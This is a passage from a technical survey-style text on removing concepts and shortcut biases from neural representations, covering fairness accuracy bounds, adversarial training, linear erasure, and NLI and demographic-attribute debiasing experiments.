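Giving the adversary the whole representation closes this loophole, but it creates a different problem when the attribute and the task label are correlated. Suppose half of all hypotheses contain a negation, half of all pairs are contradictions, and in 80% of pairs either both are true or neither is. Then 80% of pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 20% of those without.

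If the model's predictions are independent of negation, it must predict "contradiction" at the same rate $r$ in both groups. Any difference between $r$ and a group's true contradiction rate must come from errors, so the error rate is at least $|0.8-r|$ with a negation and at least $|r-0.2|$ without one. These bounds sum to at least 0.6 for any $r$. The groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least 0.3 and accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

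With $r=0.5$ and 100 pairs in each group, a model that reaches this limit recognises 50 of the 80 contradictions among pairs with a negation and misses 30. Among pairs without one, it recognises all 20 contradictions and adds 30 false ones. All 60 mistakes are on pairs where the cue gives the right answer, and the model is perfect on the 40 pairs where the cue misleads. To make its mistakes in this pattern, the model has to use the presence or absence of negation, even though its answers are statistically independent of it. The independence requirement also rules out a model that ignores negation and gets every pair right, because that model's answers would agree with the cue 80% of the time.

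Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the general version in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. When predictions are independent of group membership, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of positive labels in each group). Here the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The bound holds for every algorithm and every representation. It doesn't weight the groups by size, so overall accuracy can be much higher when one group is small. If only 10% of hypotheses contained a negation, with the same base rates, a model could reach 94% accuracy by making all its errors on those hypotheses.

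Requiring only partial independence limits accuracy less. The bound falls by the difference between the groups' prediction rates, so allowing a difference of 0.2 in the example raises the accuracy ceiling to 80%, and allowing 0.6 removes it. Zhao and Gordon tested adversaries of increasing strength on US census data, with high income as the prediction target and gender as the attribute. As they raised the strength from 0.1 to 50, the difference in prediction rates fell from 0.190 to 0.028, and the summed error of the two groups rose from 0.278 to 0.360. Most of this error had other causes, since the theoretical minimum under full independence was 0.197 and the network without an adversary had a summed error of 0.275. The last increase in strength, from 5 to 50, narrowed the difference by only 0.004 but raised the overall error from 16.6% to 20.1%.

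The ceiling does not apply to Belinkov and colleagues' hypothesis-only adversary, which lets the two vectors together determine the label. But this also makes the XOR encoder possible.

### An encoder that keeps the concept

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, ask whether the training objective would select a clean encoder even in easy conditions. They assume a frozen representation that already separates task features from concept features, where each kind of feature is enough for perfect accuracy on its own label. They also assume a max-margin loss, which favours the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest example.

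Four invented examples show the mechanism. The clean encoder outputs only the task feature, while the mixed encoder outputs the sum of the two features, divided by $\sqrt2$ to keep the weights on the same scale.

| Task feature | Concept feature | Task label | Clean output | Mixed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | positive | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | negative | −1 | −1.41 |
| 3 | −1 | positive | 3 | 1.41 |
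| −3 | 1 | negative | −3 | −1.41 |

Both outputs always have the right sign, so accuracy is 100% either way. But the clean margin is 1 and the mixed margin is 1.41, so a max-margin classifier will use the concept even though this doesn't improve accuracy. The mixed margin is larger because the concept agrees with the task label on the first two examples, which are closest to the clean boundary. The other two are far enough away to lose some distance without reducing the margin.

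Lemma 3.1 in the paper is the same result for probes, with the roles of task and concept reversed. A probe that could predict the concept perfectly from concept features will also put weight on task features if these separate the concept labels on the examples nearest the boundary it would learn from concept features alone. This is a problem for iterative nullspace projection, a removal method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it uses. If the probe weights a task feature $m$ and a concept feature $c$ equally, one deletion replaces $m$ with $(m-c)/2$, so a classifier that had relied only on the task feature now depends on the concept. Kumar and colleagues prove that no later deletion can undo this mixing and that, under mild conditions, enough deletions can erase the whole representation.

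Theorem 3.3 applies the same idea to adversarial training. The main classifier effectively uses one number from the encoder, and in the proof a linear adversary predicts the concept label from the sign of that same number. The clean and the mixed encoder both classify every training example correctly, so their outputs have the same sign on each example and the adversary makes the same predictions for both. In the table, where the concept label is the sign of the concept feature, it gets two of four right with either encoder. Because adversary accuracy is the same for both encoders, it gives no reason to choose one over the other, and the task margin favours the one that keeps the concept.

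The second part of the theorem shows that the mixed encoder can also do better than the clean one on the combined objective, which is the task loss minus the adversary's loss. This result further assumes that the task and concept labels agree on the examples nearest the clean task boundary. It also assumes that the concept features predict the task label on those examples better than they predict the concept label on the examples nearest the adversary's boundary, after scaling by the adversary's weight. Under these assumptions, the clean encoder is not an equilibrium, because moving it slightly towards the concept improves the objective.

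It is less clear how far this result applies to real language models. The proof assumes frozen features with only linear layers trained on top, whereas developers usually train the whole encoder and give the adversary a full vector. On separable data, cross-entropy training approaches the max-margin solution only in the limit of infinite training time and under some further conditions. The theorem also shows only that a worse encoder with a better score exists, not that training ends at one. However, Kumar and colleagues found that RoBERTa models not designed to meet any of these assumptions still relied on the concept, so the problem probably isn't limited to linear models.

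A stronger adversary would make things worse in the table's example. A nonlinear adversary could identify the concept from the clean encoder's output every time, because each output belongs to a single example. Each of the mixed encoder's outputs occurs once with each concept label, so no adversary could exceed 50% accuracy. The mixed encoder is therefore perfect by the entropy criterion. Yet on a new example with a task feature of 1 and a concept feature of −2, it outputs −0.71 and gives the wrong answer, while the clean encoder outputs 1.

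### Exact erasure for linear classifiers

*LEACE* introduces least-squares concept erasure, which applies a formula to a finished representation, so there is no adversary to train and no question of convergence. After erasure, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. The paper proves that this holds exactly when every class of the concept has the same average representation, or equivalently when every component of the representation has zero covariance with the concept.

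One half of the proof shows that if every class has the same average, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's loss on the real examples is at least as high as it would be if each example were replaced by its class average. When the averages are equal, the replaced examples are identical, so a constant guess does just as well on them. To make the averages equal, the method rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the concept and reverses the scaling. For a concept with two classes, this removes at most one direction. Of all affine maps that achieve the guarantee, this one changes the vectors least in mean squared distance.

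Linear guarantees do not cover nonlinear information. If one vector contains the two bits $A$ and $T$ from the earlier example, each bit averages one half whether or not the cue is present. The formula therefore removes nothing, and a small nonlinear network can still recover the cue perfectly. *LEACE* responds by applying the erasure at every layer of a deep network, partly because networks seem to represent many features linearly, which is an empirical assumption and not part of the proof.

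Even a linear classifier's decisions can depend on the concept, because the guarantee is about expected loss. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is −1, −1 and 2 for three examples without the concept and 1, 1 and −2 for three with it. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained to convergence with cross-entropy would perform at chance. But the rule "present if positive" classifies four of the six correctly, and a task classifier that used the same threshold would treat the two groups differently. So the linear version of Stacey and colleagues' claim is also too strong.

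Linear erasure has its own version of the accuracy problem. In the negation example, suppose a task score averages 1 for contradictions and 0 for other pairs, with or without a negation. Its average is then 0.8 with a negation and 0.2 without, and linear erasure requires these averages to be equal. One way to equalise them is to subtract 0.6 from every score in the negation group. Contradictions then average 0.4 with a negation and 1 without, so anyone who knows the label can read the negation from the score. He et al. prove that when the attribute and the task label are correlated, no representation that keeps a linear task signal can linearly hide the attribute both overall and among examples with the same label.

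Their own method drops the overall requirement and instead equalises the averages within each task label. They tested it on embeddings of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube. After ordinary linear erasure, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker using the embeddings did worse at predicting it overall than someone who knew only the diagnosis. With linear classifiers, the new method recovered most of the task performance lost to ordinary erasure, and its within-diagnosis leakage was close to that of ordinary erasure. The proof also applies to text, but the size of the effect may not carry over from image embeddings.

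Protecting against nonlinear classifiers reduces task performance more than protecting against linear ones, and the size of the loss depends on the representation. Akbari and colleagues measure task performance as they gradually erase an attribute. They find that erasure preserves more performance in representations from more capable models, which separate attributes better.

### What the proofs imply for later data

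If the shortcut stays as it was in training, the entropy argument applies directly, provided that the adversary, the training and the sample were good enough. But the guarantee is least useful in this case, because the cue still predicts the label and a model that strictly hides it suffers the full loss in accuracy.

Predictions that are independent of the cue in the old data may not stay independent when the cue's correlation with the label changes, and their accuracy may change too. The 70% model from the negation example would score 92.5% if cue and label agreed in only 20% of cases, because all its mistakes are on pairs where they agree. Its predictions would also become strongly dependent on negation. Independence from the cue within each label is more useful here. Suppose only the mix of cases changes, so that fewer contradictions contain a negation but those that do look the same as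 before. A representation that was independent of the cue within each label then keeps the same distribution for each label, so accuracy on each label stays the same. Adversarial training can target this property if the adversary receives the task label along with the representation.

The proofs do not apply when the cue changes form. The training distribution contained "Nobody" but not "there isn't a soul in the water", so neither the adversary nor the erasure formula constrained the vector for the new phrase. The guarantee covers the new wording only if the encoder represents it like the old one, and none of the theorems establishes that it does.

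The objective contains no term for a different shortcut, and removing the first cue can make a second more useful for predicting the label. Suppose two cues each agree with a balanced binary label 80% of the time and are independent given the label. For a model that has learned nothing else, adding the second cue to the first lowers the best possible cross-entropy loss by 0.13. With the first cue gone, the second lowers it by 0.19, so the incentive to learn it is about 50% larger. An adversary that receives the label would not penalise the second cue, because within each label that cue carries no information about the first. An adversary without the label would penalise it somewhat, but only because both cues correlate with the label, and it would penalise genuine task features for the same reason.

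## Experiments on the hypothesis-only bias in language inference

The proofs do not show whether a trained encoder removes a shortcut or only hides it from the adversary. Belinkov and colleagues tested this on SNLI, in what they believe was the first study of NLI models designed to ignore the hypothesis-only bias. They used InferSent, a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions and turns it into a single vector. Its input word vectors were pretrained and stayed fixed during training.

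### Two adversarial methods on SNLI

One of their methods was the hypothesis-only adversary with gradient reversal. The other swaps premises. In the skateboard example, the model might get "A dog runs through the woods near a cottage" as its premise, together with the old hypothesis, "Nobody is doing tricks", and the old label, contradiction. The new premise has nothing to do with the hypothesis, so a model that still answers "contradiction" has probably used the hypothesis alone. The loss is

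$$L=(1-\lambda_{\text{Rand}})\,L_{\text{NLI}}+\lambda_{\text{Rand}}\,L_{\text{swap}}$$

where $\lambda_{\text{Rand}}$ is the fraction of training pairs that receive a random premise. On those pairs, the task classifier doubles as the adversary. It learns to predict the old label, while gradient reversal trains the hypothesis encoder to prevent this. The premise encoder gets no gradient from these pairs. If $\lambda_{\text{Rand}}$ is 1, the model never trains on an intact pair.

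This method assumes that the old label is wrong for the new premise. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that a neutral pair may well stay neutral, in which case the training penalises a correct answer.

Belinkov and colleagues tried six values between 0.05 and 1 for each setting and kept the combination with the best validation accuracy. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures, using the 67% of test examples that Gururangan and colleagues had labelled easy.

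| Training | Validation | Test | SNLI-hard | Easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.25 | 84.22 | 68.02 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial classifier | 84.58 | 83.56 | 66.27 | 92.1 |
| Swapped premises | 78.45 | 78.30 | 55.60 | 89.5 |

A model that no longer relies on the shortcut should lose accuracy on the easy examples, where the shortcut helps, and hold steady or improve on the hard ones. Instead, both methods lowered accuracy more on the hard examples. The adversarial classifier lowered it by 1.75 points on hard examples and barely changed it on easy ones. Swapping premises lowered it by 12.4 points on hard examples and 2.7 on easy ones.

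Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain biases. A reviewer offered another explanation, that the hypothesis vector had lost information in general. The split between easy and hard examples fits the reviewer's explanation better, because an encoder that loses detail but keeps "Nobody" and "sleeping" will still do well on examples that can be solved from those words.

The choice of settings may also have contributed. SNLI's validation data contain the same cues as its training data, so choosing settings by validation accuracy favours those that leave the bias in place.

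### What the probe recovered

By the end of training, the adversary predicted the label poorly from the hypothesis vector, as intended. But when Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and retrained a probe on it, the probe came close to the accuracy of a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch, so the encoder retained most of the bias.

The adversary may never have been able to remove some of this information, since even a probe on an encoder with random weights had reached 63.26%. Belinkov and colleagues think the fixed word vectors may carry this much information through any encoder, and suggest that future work apply adversarial training to the word vectors too.

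The encoder and the adversary can also adapt to each other. The companion paper *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues, 2019) compares this to experiments in which two neural networks learn to exchange encrypted messages while a third tries to read them. The messages seemed secret at first, but on closer inspection the third network could read them. To reduce the risk of such adaptation, the swapped-premise method uses a single classifier for both tasks.

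Raising the adversarial classifier's settings as high as 5 didn't help much. It caused no large drop in SNLI accuracy, but results became somewhat less stable. With premise swapping, higher settings removed more of the bias, and the retrained probe eventually did worse than the one on the random encoder. However, NLI accuracy also fell, and it fell sooner when the reversed gradient was larger.

Belinkov and colleagues also examined ten words that are typical of contradictions, such as "sleeping", "Nobody" and "empty", and scored how strongly each model associated them with contradiction. The adversarial classifier lowered the score for four words, raised it for three and left three unchanged. Swapping 40% of the premises lowered the score for all ten words, by between 43% and 88%, but swapping every premise raised it for seven.

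These scores are hard to interpret. The paper defines them as the probability that the model predicts contradiction when the word is present, and gives 0.42 for "Nobody" after ordinary training. Every pair with "Nobody" is a contradiction, so by that definition the model would be wrong on 58% of them, even though it gets 84% of SNLI right overall. The score therefore probably measures something else. In any case, at least 81% of the pairs containing each of these words are contradictions, so a model that predicted contradiction much less often on them would mostly add errors.

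### Transfer to other datasets

If the shortcut is specific to SNLI, a model that has stopped using it should do better on NLI data from other sources. The companion paper tests this, and derives both methods from a task that the shortcut cannot solve: predicting the premise from the hypothesis and the label. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(P\mid y,H)=\log p(y\mid P,H)+\log p(P\mid H)-\log p(y\mid H)$$

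where $P$ is the premise, $H$ the hypothesis and $y$ the label. Belinkov and colleagues treat the middle term as constant, on the assumption that without the label the two sentences are unrelated. What remains rewards the model for predicting the label from both sentences and penalises it for predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. A hypothesis-only adversary estimates the last term directly.

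The swapped-premise method estimates that term by averaging the model's predictions over random premises, but it averages the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. The paper presents the result as a lower bound on the intended quantity. By Jensen's inequality it is an upper bound, so training can raise it without raising the intended quantity. Suppose that with two random premises, the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 to the old label. The average probability is 0.45, so the intended reward is 0.80. The reward in training is 3.5, nearly all of it from the 0.001 prediction. This may partly explain why the method is so unstable.

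#### A synthetic test

To check that the methods can work at all, Belinkov and colleagues made a dataset in which each sentence is a letter, *a* or *b*, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. In the 1,000 training examples, every entailed hypothesis had a *c* added, but the 1,000 test examples had no *c*. An ordinary model learned to rely on the *c*, and its test accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

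With a strong enough adversary, the model scored 100% on both sets. Almost every setting gave either 50% or 100%. When the multiplier on the reversed gradient was 1 or less, accuracy stayed at 50% whatever the weight of the adversarial loss. At 3.5 or more, it was always 100%. Swapping premises needed much larger multipliers to work, and it failed when too many premises were random.

In their main experiments on real data, Belinkov and colleagues used multipliers of at most 1, a range in which the adversary had no effect on the synthetic test. They suggest that real data need smaller multipliers because the synthetic shortcut was clear-cut. That may be right, but then the synthetic test provides little evidence about whether the multipliers used on real data were large enough.

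#### Twelve target datasets

They then trained on SNLI and tested on twelve other datasets, including SNLI-hard and counting the two halves of MultiNLI's evaluation data separately. The adversarial classifier beat ordinary training on nine of them, with a median gain of 1.2 points across all twelve, but lowered the SNLI score by an average of 1.1 points. Swapping premises helped on only five, by up to 31 points, and lowered the SNLI score by an average of 11.2 points.

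Some of those large gains came from models that could no longer do the original task. The model that gained 17.3 points on the ADD-ONE-RTE dataset lost 49.6 points on SNLI, which left it at 34.6%, about what it would score by always giving the most frequent label.

Belinkov and colleagues expected the methods to help most on target datasets with different biases from SNLI, or none. To compare biases, they trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on each target. It beat the majority baseline only on MultiNLI, by about 10 points, so MultiNLI appears to share some of SNLI's cues. The table groups the adversarial classifier's gains by this comparison, with averages calculated from the paper's results. The stronger settings range from 1.5 to 5.

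| Bias in the target dataset | Datasets | Average gain | Average gain, stronger settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to SNLI's | MultiNLI (two sets) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Different from SNLI's | SPR, SciTail, FN+, JOCI | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Little or none | SICK, MPE, DPR, ADD-ONE-RTE, GLUE diagnostic | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| SNLI-hard | | −1.8 | −4.2 |

The results with the original settings do not show the expected pattern. MultiNLI gained more than the datasets without a noticeable bias did on average, and the average gain for datasets with a different bias would be 0.5 points without SPR, which gained 6.5. The results with stronger settings fit the prediction, although SICK accounts for 11 of the points in its group. Belinkov and colleagues report improvements on the unbiased datasets ranging from 0.45 points with the adversarial classifier to 31.11 points with swapped premises.

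They also fine-tuned the SNLI models on the target data. On SICK, which has about 10,000 examples, starting from either adversarially trained model gave better results with most amounts of data, especially very small amounts. On MultiNLI, it made little or no difference.

### More adversaries

Stacey and colleagues suspected that a single adversary was too weak for vectors as long as InferSent's, which have 2,048 dimensions, so they trained the encoder against up to 20 separately randomly initialised linear adversaries at once. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best of 20 retrained linear probes for each vector size.

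| Adversaries | 256 dimensions | 512 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions | 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| One | 44 | 52 | 58 | 62 |
| Five | 42 | 45 | 53 | 58 |
| Ten | 43 | 44 | 52 | 57 |
| Twenty | 44 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

With a 2,048-dimensional encoder, one adversary barely lowers the accuracy with which the bias can be recovered, which explains why Belinkov and colleagues could recover so much of it. Twenty adversaries lower the accuracy to 53%, which is still 19 points above the majority baseline, compared with 32 points at the start. More than half of the recoverable bias therefore remains, while smaller encoders lose far more of it.

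Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison between one and five adversaries with ten random seeds for each. The average fell from 61.6% to 58.7% at 2,048 dimensions, from 58.9% to 52.6% at 1,024 and from 49.8% to 45.8% at 512. These three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the 0.6-point difference at 256 dimensions was not.

The number of dimensions matters partly because a linear adversary acts on so few at a time. It has one weight vector for each of the three labels, and its gradient with respect to the hypothesis vector is a weighted sum of these, with weights that add up to zero. The gradient therefore lies in the same plane for every example, so at each step one adversary can change the hypothesis vectors along only two directions out of 2,048, while 20 adversaries can cover up to 40.

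Extra adversaries help only if they differ. The loss of a linear classifier is convex, so if all 20 were fully trained at every step, they would make the same predictions and 19 would be redundant. The ensemble probably works because in practice the adversaries lag behind the encoder, and while they do, those with different starting points pick up different cues. The weight of the adversarial loss alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the objective averages the adversaries' losses instead of adding them up.

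Raising a single adversary's strength to 0.9 or more removed more bias, but NLI accuracy dropped sharply. With 20 adversaries, accuracy held up even at a strength of 0.999.

#### Linear and nonlinear classifiers

All the figures so far come from linear adversaries and linear probes. Stacey and colleagues also tried a small network with two nonlinear layers in each role:

| Adversaries | Probe | 2,048 dimensions, 10 adversaries | 512 dimensions, 5 adversaries |
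|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 56 | 44 |
| Linear | Nonlinear | 66 | 66 |
| Nonlinear | Linear | 61 | 55 |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | 62 | 60 |

At 512 dimensions, the linear probe scores only 44%, but a nonlinear probe scores 66% on the same kind of encoder, about what a linear probe scores without adversarial training. The encoder had kept most of the bias in a form that a linear classifier could not easily detect. Nonlinear adversaries lowered the nonlinear probe's score, though never below 60%, and they were worse than linear ones at hiding the bias from a linear probe. Stacey and colleagues suggest that nonlinear adversaries may need larger ensembles, which they did not test.

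Their guarantee holds only for linear classifiers, so it doesn't cover many task classifiers. For example, the classifier that Belinkov and colleagues describe in their companion paper has a hidden layer.

### Why the studies disagree on SNLI-hard

With one adversary, Belinkov and colleagues' model lost 1.75 points on SNLI-hard. Stacey and colleagues' model, also with one adversary, gained about 1.1 points over ten seeds, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). With twenty adversaries, it gained 1.6 points, which was significant (p = 0.015).

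The baseline scores differ by more than any of these changes. Stacey and colleagues' ordinary model scored 65.72% on SNLI-hard, compared with 68.02% for Belinkov and colleagues' model. With 20 adversaries, Stacey and colleagues' model reached 67.4%, still below Belinkov and colleagues' model without debiasing. *HypoNLI* reports 69.3% for ordinary InferSent on the same examples. The three ordinary versions of this one architecture differ by up to 3.6 points, so a change of one or two points is weak evidence unless the same group ran both the ordinary and debiased models repeatedly, as Stacey and colleagues did.

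The set-ups also differ in ways that could reverse the sign of the effect. Belinkov and colleagues describe separate encoders for the premise and the hypothesis, whereas Stacey and colleagues use one encoder for both, so their reversed gradient also changes how the model encodes premises. The two groups also define and tune the adversarial strength differently. Neither study isolates these factors, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

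Stacey and colleagues' comparison with product of experts is more informative, because all the models share a baseline. The figures in the easy column are again calculated from the other two, assuming that the same model produced both.

| Change from ordinary training | SNLI test set | SNLI-hard | Easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary | +0.2 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Twenty adversaries | +0.8 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
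| Product of experts | −3.9 | +4.2 | −7.9 |

Only product of experts shows a large shift in accuracy from easy to hard examples, as we would expect from a model that relies less on the shortcut. Training with twenty adversaries raised accuracy on both kinds. That is better for most users, but it looks as much like a general benefit, such as less overfitting, as like the effect of removing a bias that helped on the easy examples.

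Removing the cues from the training data produces the same kind of shift as product of experts. *HypoNLI* lists patterns of up to three words that predict a label, then deletes the training examples that contain them. Deleting examples with patterns that predict their label more than 70% of the time leaves 43.8% of SNLI. InferSent trained on this subset scored 61.5% on test examples where the patterns mislead and 86.4% where they help. Training on a random subset of the same size gave 56.0% and 96.9%, so the smaller training set did not cause the shift. However, the same patterns were used to select both the training subset and the test examples, which favours the method.

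### What a small transfer gain can show

Stacey and colleagues report average gains of 1.6 points with one adversary, 2.5 with an ensemble of twenty and 1.2 with product of experts. These averages cover 13 test sets, including SNLI's own, where product of experts is expected to lose accuracy. Most of the ensemble's advantage comes from two others, FN+ and SPR, where it gains 12.2 and 13.5 points. On the remaining ten, product of experts has the largest average gain, at 1.0 points, compared with 0.6 for the ensemble and 0.3 for one adversary.

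The gains on FN+ and SPR are also hard to attribute to better reasoning. Both datasets have only two labels, entailed and not entailed, yet the ordinary model scored 38.4% on one and 30.4% on the other. The ensemble's largest gain was on SPR, where it still scored only 43.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A model can make gains like these by changing how often it gives each answer. Suppose 30% of the pairs in a two-label dataset are entailed. A model that answers "entailed" at random 70% of the time gets 42% right. If training makes it answer "entailed" only 50% of the time, it gets 50% right, although it is still guessing. This can affect SNLI models because researchers have to convert their three labels into two, counting both neutral and contradiction as "not entailed".

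Baselines on the target datasets are also unstable. Belinkov and colleagues' ordinary model scored 25.6% on SICK and 52.5% on SPR. Stacey and colleagues tried to match that experiment and got 50.6% on SICK and 30.4% on SPR. These differences of more than 20 points are much larger than nearly every gain that either group reports.

Choosing settings separately for each target dataset gives adversarial training a further advantage. Belinkov and colleagues picked the best of 36 combinations for each dataset, using that dataset's development set. If none of the 36 affected the bias, and target accuracy varied only as it would between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of one point, the best would still score about two points above an average run, and a large development set would be enough to identify it. The median change across their twelve datasets was smaller, at 1.2 points.

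Stacey and colleagues sensibly propose that a gain in transfer should count as evidence of debiasing only if the representations also contain less bias. Their ensemble meets this standard when bias is measured with linear probes. A stricter standard would also require lower accuracy on examples that the shortcut solves, an unchanged distribution of answers, and a gain that persists across seeds. None of the adversarial results in these studies meets all of these conditions.

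### Pretrained transformers

All the adversarial experiments above used recurrent encoders from before BERT. Pretraining has since raised SNLI-hard scores much further than adversarial training did. *HypoNLI* reports scores of 69.3% for InferSent, 80.3% for BERT and 82.7% for RoBERTa with ordinary training. The 13.4-point gap between InferSent and RoBERTa is about eight times the gain from 20 adversaries. The shortcut still affects the newer models. RoBERTa scores 98.9% where *HypoNLI*'s patterns point to the right answer and 75.8% where they point to a wrong one.

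In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT and BART, a pretrained model that generates text, to produce the premise from the hypothesis and a label. The companion paper had only approximated this task. Their models classify a pair by choosing the label that makes the real premise most probable, assuming all labels are equally likely beforehand. Averaged over all possible premises, such a model gives each label a probability of one third whatever the hypothesis is, so the hypothesis alone cannot make any label more likely.

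| BART on SNLI | Test | SNLI-hard | Correlation with a hypothesis-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.8 | 81.0 | 0.27 |
| Generative classifier | 70.8 | 73.2 | −0.03 |
| Generative, then fine-tuned to classify | 86.3 | 82.2 | 0.09 |

By these measures, the generative classifier has almost no hypothesis-only bias left, but it is eight points less accurate than the ordinary classifier on examples where the bias doesn't help. Asael and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of generating whole sentences. Human annotators who marked the words that explain an SNLI label highlighted fewer than 21% of the words in the premise on average, so most of the words the model learns to generate don't affect the answer. Fine-tuning recovered the lost accuracy but brought back some of the bias. The final model was 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary one on SNLI-hard and 4.5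 points less accurate on the full test set.

A small gap between ordinary and hard accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a method works. *HypoNLI* has a more extreme case. Deleting every SNLI training example with even a weakly predictive pattern left 4% of the data and cut InferSent's gap between easy and hard examples from 38.3 points to 8.6. Accuracy on the hard examples also fell, from 58.9% to 56.0%, so the gap narrowed only because accuracy on the easy examples fell more.

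Comparisons with the older adversarial results also need care. Asael and colleagues list Stacey and colleagues' method at 79.39% on SNLI and 69.92% on SNLI-hard, a gap of 9.5 points, but these are the figures Stacey and colleagues report for product of experts. Stacey and colleagues' own method, an adversarial ensemble, scored 84.1% and 67.4%. That gap of 16.7 points is only 0.9 points narrower than with ordinary training.

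Asael and colleagues did not train BERT or BART against a hypothesis-only adversary, so their experiments don't establish how well the ensemble would work on a transformer. Stacey and colleagues' results suggest that bias would be harder to remove from a transformer. They found it harder to remove from longer vectors, and a transformer passes a separate vector for every token from layer to layer. Many of these vectors already contain information from the premise.

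## Removing a labelled attribute and checking what remains

In the hypothesis-only experiments, the adversary and the task classifier predicted the same label. Removing a labelled attribute is a fairer test, especially if the attribute is unrelated to the task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data so that the two were unrelated.

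### What a new attacker recovers

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder is a small recurrent network that turns a tweet into a vector of 300 numbers. The task classifier and the adversary have the same design, and both receive this vector. The two tasks were to predict whether a tweet contained a positive or a negative emoji (sentiment classification) and whether it addressed another user (mention detection). Elazar and Goldberg deleted the emojis and user names, so the model had to rely on the other words.

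The attributes were race, gender and age, each with two values. Annotators labelled gender and age for 436 Twitter users by looking up their names, photographs and LinkedIn profiles. An earlier model had inferred the race labels from each tweet's words and its author's location, so they actually separate tweets that resemble African American English from tweets that resemble Standard American English. Race is therefore an extreme case, because its label partly depends on the text itself.

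Elazar and Goldberg then used a retrained probe, which they call the attacker, to measure what was left. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the last column of the table is calculated from the attacker's accuracy above that.

| Task and attribute | Network trained on the attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 59% |
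| Mention, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 39% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 16% |
| Mention, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 22% |

The adversary scored close to 50% in all four cases, so its score did not show that the attribute was still there. In the sentiment and race experiment, the adversary scored 49.0% and the attacker 56.0%, although the two had the same architecture and used the same tweets. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker scored 59.7%.

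Overfitting is not the main reason the attribute remains recoverable. If it were, the encoder would hide the attribute in the training tweets but not in new ones. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. These attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attribute was still recoverable from tweets that the adversary had seen many times. The entropy argument assumes that the adversary becomes the best possible classifier for the encoder it faces, but this adversary never did.

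They also tested which part of the encoder leaked by combining word vectors and recurrent layers from two encoders, one that leaked a lot and one that leaked little. The attacker scored 59.3% with the leakier encoder's word vectors and the other's recurrent layers, and 67.8% with the opposite combination, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent layers. Belinkov and colleagues had suspected the word vectors in their own model, but those vectors were fixed, whereas the ones here were trained against the adversary.

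The word vectors still contributed somewhat to the attackers' success. The attackers consistently recovered the race label of some tweets, such as "Going over Bae house", and these tweets tended to contain rarer words than those on which the attackers disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words received too few updates during training to lose their association with one group.

### Stronger and more varied adversaries

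Elazar and Goldberg tried giving the adversary a larger hidden layer, changing its strength, and using several adversaries with different starting points. The table shows the attacker's accuracy for the best setting of each.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary, default settings | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Larger hidden layer | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
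| Different strength | 56.8 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

Using five adversaries helped in all three cases, but no setting reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance. The attacker's lowest accuracy was 53.2%, for age, at an adversarial strength of 5, which also reduced accuracy on the main task from 74.7% to 69.0%. At the same strength, the sentiment classifier learned nothing. With ten adversaries, the model could not be trained on the main task either.

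The table probably overstates the benefit of these changes somewhat, since it shows the best of several settings and results vary erratically between them. For age, an adversary with 500 hidden units reduced the attacker's accuracy to 54.3%, but one with 5,000 left it at 60.2%, slightly higher than with no adversary. With 10,000 test tweets, the sampling error is only about half a point, so much of this variation must come from training.

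Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment on data in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group and 80% of those with the other sentiment came from the other group. The attacker, which they trained and tested on balanced data, scored 73.5% without an adversary, 60.6% with one and 58.6% with five. Two adversaries were much less effective than one, and the attacker scored 70.8% against them.

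To keep several adversaries from learning the same thing, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that pushes them apart:

$$L_{\text{diff}}=\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert h_i^{\top}h_j\rVert_F^2$$

Here $h_i$ contains adversary $i$'s hidden-layer outputs, and the double bars with the subscript $F$ denote the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when these outputs are orthogonal for every pair of adversaries, and large when two adversaries have learned the same features.

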